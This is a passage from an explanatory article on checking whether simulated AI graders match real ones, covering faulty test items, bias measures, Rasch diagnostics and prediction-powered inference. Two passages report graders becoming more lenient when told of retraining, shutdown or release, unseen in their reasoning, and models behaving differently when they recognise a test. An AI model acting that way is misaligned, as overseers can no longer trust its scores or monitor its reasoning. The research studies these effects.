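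Then Ballı read about twenty of the items and found that DeepSeek's false answers broke off after a few words. The software limited every reply to five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which was enough for a grader to answer "A" or "B" but not for a model to write a sentence. Gemini's items were unaffected because they went through a different part of the program. None of DeepSeek's false answers was usable. Of these, 81% began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "Of course", and 12% were identical to the true answer, so there was no right choice.

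After Ballı fixed the limit and generated new items, 98.8% of them were valid and GLM's accuracy rose to 100%. The earlier checks measured only how graders responded to the items, so they could confirm that the response was stable but could not detect that the items made no sense.

The same fault distorted the measurement of a real preference. Ballı also tested whether graders prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it. DeepSeek's model chose the bulleted version less than half the time when the answer was one or two words long, but 81% of the time when it was 16 words or more. Measuring this on the truncated items would have given the wrong direction for normal ones.

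Ballı's main remedy is to read 15 to 20 items from every condition before calculating anything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items all look fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 30% of the items are faulty, the chance that a sample of 15 contains no faulty items is about 0.5%. If 10% are faulty, the chance is about 21%, and the sample needs 44 items to bring it below 1%. Ballı also recommends reporting how long the generated items are and how many are fragments or copies.

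If a program makes test items by a fixed rule, another program can check them. Ballı made false sentences by changing a number in 50 true ones, deliberately left 20 unchanged, and caught all 20 by comparing each sentence with its original. In the padding experiment, a similar check could confirm that every padded answer contains the original text and is 100 words longer. It would not detect padding that accidentally improves the answer, so somebody would still have to read a sample.

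Test materials can also be cleaner than real ones. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 3,822 AI-written responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two workers lacked stamina. Four AI graders judged whether each response favoured one person, the other, or neither. The researchers then added typos and slang, removed punctuation, and had the graders judge the responses again. At a realistic level of noise, the least stable grader changed 4% to 12% of its verdicts, depending on the type of noise, and the most stable changed 1% to 2%.

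These changes mostly went from neutral to biased, in ratios as high as 120 to 1. A simulated grader whose random errors are equally likely in both directions would therefore misrepresent how a measure of social bias behaves on real posts. Testing the measure on clean text and then using it on messy text would make the posts look more biased than they are. Adding realistic errors to the test texts at least shows how large this effect is for a particular grader.

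### Consequences, labels and tests

An AI grader's scores may depend on the reason for grading stated in the prompt, whereas a formula gives the same score regardless. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weights models classify 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They then added a short passage to the prompt and repeated the test. The passage warned either that low scores would lead to the graded model being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

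DeepSeek-R1-32B, a distilled reasoning model, changed the most. It called 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses unsafe with the ordinary prompt, but only 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so someone monitoring that reasoning would probably not have noticed their influence.

The typical effect was much smaller. The paper reports average shifts of about 3 percentage points towards leniency, but averaging its detailed results for the two safety datasets gives between 1 and 2 points. Of the 72 comparisons on those datasets, 46 moved towards leniency, 10 didn't change and 16 moved towards strictness.

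The cause is also uncertain. The researchers expected the warning about release to make graders stricter, but it did not. The graders may have reacted to the extra text rather than to the consequences it described. A control prompt with an equally long and urgent passage about something irrelevant would help test this and would be easy to add, but the study did not include one.

Labels have a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told graders, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Graders scored the same selections 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on the seven-point scale when told the selections were their own, whoever had made them. In the medical study, however, showing the models' real names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. A real name doesn't convey the same thing as "your own selection",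 since a model may not connect a product name with itself.

Earlier scores may also influence graders. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies graders that see a previous evaluation alongside the work. In the numerical task where it tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect on scores. If the grader doesn't need the earlier score, the obvious alternative is to leave it out of the prompt.

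A grader may also recognise when someone is testing it. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reviews evidence that models answering questions change their behaviour when a prompt resembles a test, for example by writing longer or more cautious answers without necessarily doing the task better. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether models acting as graders do the same.

When real graders differ from the simulated ones, the problem is identifiability as well as misspecification. Suppose one grader adds 0.1 marks for padding when it recognises a test and 0.5 marks otherwise, while another adds 0.1 marks in both situations. The two would produce the same data in any test they recognised, so no number of answers from such tests could distinguish them. An experimenter can simulate both graders but can't learn from the simulation which one the real grader resembles.

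The researcher can make the test look like ordinary work by using the same prompt as in normal grading, not mentioning an experiment, scattering the padded answers among real ones, and putting the two versions of each answer in separate conversations. If the length bonus is then much larger than in an obvious test, the obvious test was measuring behaviour that doesn't carry over to ordinary grading.

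## How can the match between simulated and real graders be checked?

Researchers can't prove that a real grader works like a simulated one, but they can look for evidence that it doesn't. The table starts with the check that takes the least work, which uses scores the researcher already has, and ends with those that need human scores or new grading tasks.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
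|---|---|---|
| Compare simulated scores with real ones | A simulated grader whose scores look unlike the real grader's | Different graders that produce the same scores |
| Add a known effect to real scores | A measure that can't cope with the real grader's noise | Whether the real effect takes the same form |
| Compare AI scores with human scores on a random sample | A wrong conclusion about the work being graded | Which habit caused the grader's errors |
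| Predict the grader's behaviour on new tasks | A match that holds only where the researcher tuned the simulation | Tasks and grader versions outside the sample |

### Comparing simulated and real scores

The researcher runs the measure on the real grader, simulates a grader with the values the measure returns, and compares the two sets of scores. In the earlier padding example, the simulated grader added 0.5 marks to every padded answer, while the real one added 1 mark to weak answers and nothing to good ones. If half the answers are weak and the noise is the same as before, the two graders would give these results on average.

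| Difference between padded and unpadded scores | Simulated grader | Real grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Average for weak answers | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average for good answers | 0.5 | 0 |

The averages match because the researcher chose the simulated bonus to make them match. The standard deviations are too close to tell apart with 200 pairs, since each has a standard error of about 0.07. Only splitting the answers by quality reveals the mismatch. With 100 pairs in each half, the real grader's bonus differs by 1 mark between weak and good answers, which is five standard errors from zero.

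The researcher can split the answers by quality using the grader's own scores for the unpadded versions. Those scores are also compared with the scores for the padded versions, so sorting by them creates the statistical illusion described earlier, and even a grader with a constant bonus will seem to favour weak answers. The simulated scores contain the same illusion, so comparing real and simulated graders is still fair if the researcher sorts both sets of scores in the same way.

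It also helps to decide in advance how close the match must be. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets from its fitted models, each the same size as the real one, and calculated three group averages, such as how often participants switched their choice. The researchers accepted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the real one, rejected it if fewer than 2.5% were, and otherwise left it undecided. With little data, the simulated averages vary widely, so this rule tends to leave the statistic undecided, whereas an ordinary significance test would tend to find no difference, which is easy to mistake for a match. Group averages alone would still miss the problem in the padding example.

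Researchers also examine residuals, the gaps between the scores a grader gave and the scores the fitted model predicted. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the same kind of model to eight human graders and to 17 AI graders of news summaries. Overall fit looked good for both groups, with standardised residuals close to the ideal mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, but the large residuals were distributed differently across criteria. The paper counted a summary as "hard" on a criterion if its typical residual was above the group's median. On consistency, 75% of summaries were hard for the AI graders and 51% for the human graders. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

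Across all criteria, the size of the residuals had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the two groups. The correlation is probably low partly by chance, because each human figure averages only eight residuals. The differences between criteria are less likely to be due to chance, and they mean that a simulated grader with noise modelled on human graders would be too noisy on some criteria and not noisy enough on others.

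Having a grader mark the same essay several times, as in Sunkavalli's study, helps to separate the residuals into consistent reactions to the essay and noise that changes from one marking to the next. A good simulation should reproduce both.

Even a perfect fit can come with a wrong estimate, as with the simulator that set every answer's quality one point too high.

### Poor fit as information

A researcher who finds a mismatch will usually add a parameter, such as a length bonus that depends on quality. Rasch measurement, the tradition behind the many-facet model, instead keeps the model fixed and treats poor fit as information about the graders, the questions on the scoring form or the quality being measured. It does this because comparisons between graders should not depend on which questions they answered. If one grader is harsher than another on some questions and more lenient on others,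 no single severity value describes the difference, although a more flexible model would still return a number.

Sachdeva and Boudol applied this approach to nine language models that answered ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments, such as whether the comment insulted or dehumanised someone. Most questions had five possible answers, and each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated steps were in no consistent order. When steps are out of order, at least one of the middle answers is never the most likely, however hateful the comment.

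Agreement between the models did not reveal this problem. It was fairly high on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Rasch remedy is to merge answers that graders don't use as intended. The dataset's creators had already done this for human graders, reducing the genocide question to two answers.

Sachdeva and Boudol also let each model's severity vary by question, as a diagnostic. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their other answers suggested, and they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more severe, meaning less likely to give the more hateful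 answer.

A simulated grader with one fixed severity would show none of this. Adding the missing parameters makes sense for a recovery test because it makes the simulated graders more realistic. But the Rasch approach, unlike the recovery test, raises the question of whether a single severity figure for these models is worth reporting at all.

### Simulating from a real grader's estimates

Researchers can also base the simulation on real graders from the start. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, propose a measure of how strongly a grader's chance of passing a student depends on the student's ability. They estimated it for four people who had graded essays by 363 students on four topics. They then simulated the same four graders from those estimates, varied each one's severity from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1, and refitted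 the model, with 200 repeats per condition.

This shows how the measure behaves with realistic values and amounts of data. For example, the results suggested that one lenient grader would separate students better by being stricter on three of the four topics. That advice depends on the model describing these four people. The simulation is not evidence that it does, because the same model generated and analysed the scores.

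In their other simulation, they fitted a model that wrongly assumed all 20 simulated graders were equally good at telling strong students from weak ones. The estimates of severity were almost unaffected, with average errors of at most 0.04. The estimates of student ability were badly compressed, and the best student, with a true ability of 2.74, was estimated 2.12 too low. The estimates of how well graders could separate students were also wrong. The worst grader had a true value of 0.04, and the estimate was 0.83 too high. Because a mismatch can badly distort one estimate and barely affect another, it makes sense to check fit mainly in the respects that affect the measure being tested.

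### Separating several habits at once

A simulated grader often fits badly because it lacks a habit that the real grader has. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that estimates several habits together. Each answer gets an underlying score:

underlying score = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the AI system that wrote the answer + further terms

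Estimated cut-off points then turn the underlying score into a mark from 1 to 10. The researcher chooses the terms to match the habits they suspect graders have.

| Term | What it measures | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Severity | Several graders marking the same answers |
| Combination of grader and AI system | Favouring particular systems, including the grader's own | At least two graders and two systems |
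| Question | Questions that get low marks from everyone | Several answers to each question |
| Combination of grader and question | Unusual severity on particular questions | Several answers to each question, from several graders |
| Length, separately for each grader | Preference for longer answers | Answers of different lengths |

The researcher fits the model with and without a given term, such as one for self-preference, and checks which version better predicts scores left out of the fitting. If the term doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to include it.

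The framework can also help separate random disagreement from systematic disagreement. In one example, graders agreed less than expected by chance. Dubois and colleagues simulated new scores from the fitted model, once with each grader's severity included and once with it removed. Agreement was much higher with severity removed, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity.

Dubois and colleagues use only simulated data in their paper. Their examples show how to interpret the estimates but don't compare them with the parameter values set in the simulation, so they don't test whether the model can recover those values. Because the data are simulated, the examples also can't show whether real graders fit the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short account of the framework, advises evaluating a grader for the specific task it will do.

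Dubois and colleagues interpret the length term as a preference for long answers regardless of quality, but the model doesn't hold quality fixed within a pair of systems. If a system's longer answers are also its better ones, the term has the same fault as the failed regression design. Comparing the AI grader's length term with a human grader's is safer. If both graders respond to quality in the same way, the difference between their terms shows how much more the AI grader rewards length than the human does.

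### Adding a known effect to real scores

A researcher can take the noise from a real grader's scores instead of from a formula, which only approximates it. Suppose a real grader scores 2,000 unpadded answers twice, in separate conversations. The researcher picks 200 of the answers at random, adds 0.5 to the second score of each, runs the measure, and repeats this 1,000 times with different answers. The noise then includes everything the real grader does, such as giving unreadable replies or overusing the mark 7.

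If a measure only averages differences, adding 0.5 to every second score raises the average difference by exactly 0.5 for any grader, so the size of the result is uninformative. Researchers learn instead from how often the measure detects the added effect and how often it reports one when they add nothing. The size matters for more elaborate measures, or if researchers cut scores above 10 back to 10 to match the real scale.

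Another way to make a null case from real scores is to randomly swap two AI systems' scores on each item, so that neither system is better on average. Ian Arawjo did this with benchmark scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* to test methods for comparing two systems. With continuous scores, a standard paired t-test reported a difference 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. A basic bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did so 6.1% of the time, and 7.0% with only 20 items. Swapping keeps the real sizes of the differences but makes large gains and large losses equally common, which they may not be in the original data.

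The weakness of adding effects to scores is that the researcher still decides what form the effect takes. For example, if a grader gives only whole marks, the researcher could add 1 mark to either a random half of the answers or the weak half to raise the average by 0.5. A measure that recovers 0.5 in both cases has passed, but the test doesn't show which pattern, if either, the real grader follows.

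Adding the effect to the answers avoids this problem, because the grader then has to read and react to it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used language models to rewrite answers to include a feature known to sway graders, such as an assertive tone. Two doctoral students checked random samples from the two versions of the procedure. They found the feature in 95% of the rewritten answers from one version and 87% from the other. The better answer of each pair was still better in 97% and 96% of cases, respectively.

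Here the researcher knows which answers have the feature but not how many marks it is worth to the grader. Rewrites that fail to add the feature also weaken the measured effect. If a tone is worth 0.5 marks and 13% of the rewritten answers lack it, the average effect is 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.44 marks.

### Correcting AI scores with human ones

Human scores allow a check that needs no assumption about the form of a grader's bias. Prediction-powered inference estimates an AI grader's average error on a small sample that people have also scored, and uses it to correct the result for all the work. Suppose an AI grader scores 1,000 answers and averages 7.0 marks. People score 50 of those answers, chosen at random. On these 50, the AI grader averages 7.2 and the people average 6.5, so the AI grader is about 0.7 marks too generous:

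corrected average = 7.0 − (7.2 − 6.5) = 6.3

The human scores alone would give 6.5. The corrected figure is lower because, judging by the AI scores, the 50 answers were slightly better than the rest.

The corrected estimate is also more precise than one based on the human scores alone. If both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 2 marks and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.28 without the correction and about 0.15 with it. A refined version of the method gives the AI scores a weight between 0 and 1, so that an AI grader whose scores carry little information has little influence on the estimate.

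The gain depends on how well the AI scores predict the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human scores that would be equally informative on their own:

equivalent human scores = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of answers people scored, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between human and AI scores. With 30 human scores, 300 answers and ρ² = 0.4, the result is about 47, so the AI grader is worth about 17 extra human scores. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using an AI grader if ρ² is below 0.2.

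### False findings at high agreement

Researchers often report that an AI grader agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if they were human scores. Arawjo tested this practice using simulated graders with biases like those of real ones, such as favouring long answers, applied singly and in combination. The risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was high. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk peaked where common agreement statistics were between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as "almost perfect", and became normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no judgements, better agreement reduced the risk, but a grader with an agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

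For example, suppose two groups of 400 answers are equally good, with a standard deviation in quality of 1 mark, and two AI graders both score the second group 0.2 marks too high.

| | Noisy grader | Precise grader |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of random error | 2 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with true quality | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Standard error of the difference between groups | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Chance of a false finding | 24% | 77% |

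The two graders are equally biased, but the precise one, which agrees better with people, is three times as likely to produce a false finding. This is because the noisy grader's random errors partly hide its bias.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to nine common significance tests. In the simulations described earlier, these corrected tests kept false positives close to 5%. In a further simulation of the complete software, they detected real differences between three groups about 9 percentage points more often than tests that used only the human scores.

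### Tests on real scores

Arawjo also tested the corrections on real sets of human and AI scores, and false positives again stayed close to the intended rate. One demonstration used 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained human graders had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI graders then marked the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores.

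A researcher who didn't have all the human scores might check the AI average against 30 human-scored essays per topic. The agreement was 0.66, which counts as "substantial". But an ordinary test on the AI scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI graders had marked essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and essays on distance learning 0.06 points too low. With the correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

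Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of which essays had human scores. The uncorrected analysis gave the same false finding every time, since it never uses the human scores. The corrected test found a difference in 5% of cases. When Arawjo also required at least one pair of topics to differ, the figure was 3.7%, the same as for an analysis of the human scores alone. The correction was therefore no better at avoiding false findings than ignoring the AI graders, but it was more precise, with 30 human scores per topic giving as much precision as about 47 would have given alone.

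Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so they can't be used to test whether the correction finds a real difference. A simulated example tests this with a new version of an AI interview coach. Its feedback is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale but also shorter, and the AI grader rewards length. Over 60 simulated datasets, the average gain was 0.24 points in the uncorrected scores and 1.46 in the corrected ones.

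The correction depends on people scoring a random sample of the same work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that it becomes biased if the sample contains a different share of good answers from the rest, even if the grader itself behaves in the same way. Take a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. In a human-scored sample where half the answers are correct, it accepts 60%, so its error appears to be 10 percentage points. If 80% of the remaining answers are correct, it accepts 78% of them, and subtracting 10 gives 68% instead of 80%. Working from the two acceptance rates gives the right answer:

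(0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80

This alternative assumes the acceptance rates are the same in both sets, which may also be false. A random sample from the work in question avoids the problem. The researcher also shouldn't use the sampled answers to improve the grader's instructions, because the grader would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

Prediction-powered inference corrects conclusions about the work, such as whether one topic's essays are better than another's, but it doesn't validate every measure of the grader's behaviour. In the first example, the corrected average of 6.3 is equally compatible with a grader that is generous to everyone and one that rewards length. To check a measure of length bias, people would have to score some answers both with and without padding. If the AI grader scores the padded versions 0.9 marks higher than people do and the unpadded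 ones 0.4 higher, it adds 0.5 marks more for padding than people do. The measure can be checked against that figure, provided that human scoring is the right standard.

### From checked outcomes to new ones

Researchers who use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments often show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it to answer questions that nobody has put to people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that resemblance on the outcomes already checked doesn't guarantee resemblance on new ones.

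One study they cite found that language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. A model that always reported an effect in the expected direction would have a very high reproduction rate.

Hullman and colleagues give two reasons why a model that has matched human results in the past may not do so in a new study. The model may have seen the published experiments during training, which wouldn't help it with new ones. Its errors may also be related to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose a model predicts people's donations correctly on average, but its predictions are $1 too high for one party's supporters and $1 too low for the other's. Its estimate of the gap between the parties will be off by $2. In a simulation that Hullman and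 colleagues describe, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The argument about related errors applies directly when AI graders replace human ones. Hullman confirms this in a reply to a reader who asked about using language models to rate texts, in the comments under *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper. The argument also seems to apply when a simulated grader stands in for a real one. A simulated grader that matches a real grader's average and spread of scores may still react differently to padding, and this error would mislead someone testing a measure of length bias.

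The argument about training data applies only to simulated graders that are language models, because a formula has no training data. However, a researcher makes a similar mistake by adjusting a formula's settings to fit one set of scores and then checking the fit on the same scores.

Hullman and colleagues recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference, which combine the model's answers with real human answers. These methods are less well suited to studying a grader's severity or length bias, because the researcher has no sample of true values to use in place of the human answers, and human scores show only how the grader differs from people.

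Researchers can still measure how well a match extends to new cases if they define those cases in advance. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that listed all the variants of a task, drew a random sample, and used part of the sample to find the best instructions for the model and the rest to test the model's predictions. A researcher studying graders might combine 12 school subjects, 5 answer lengths and 4 scoring guides into 240 conditions. After tuning the simulated grader on some of them, the researcher could compare it with the real one on 40 others chosen at random. If the two match in 36 of the 40, they probably match in 77% to 96% of the conditions not used for tuning. That estimate doesn't apply to a thirteenth subject or to the next version of the grader.
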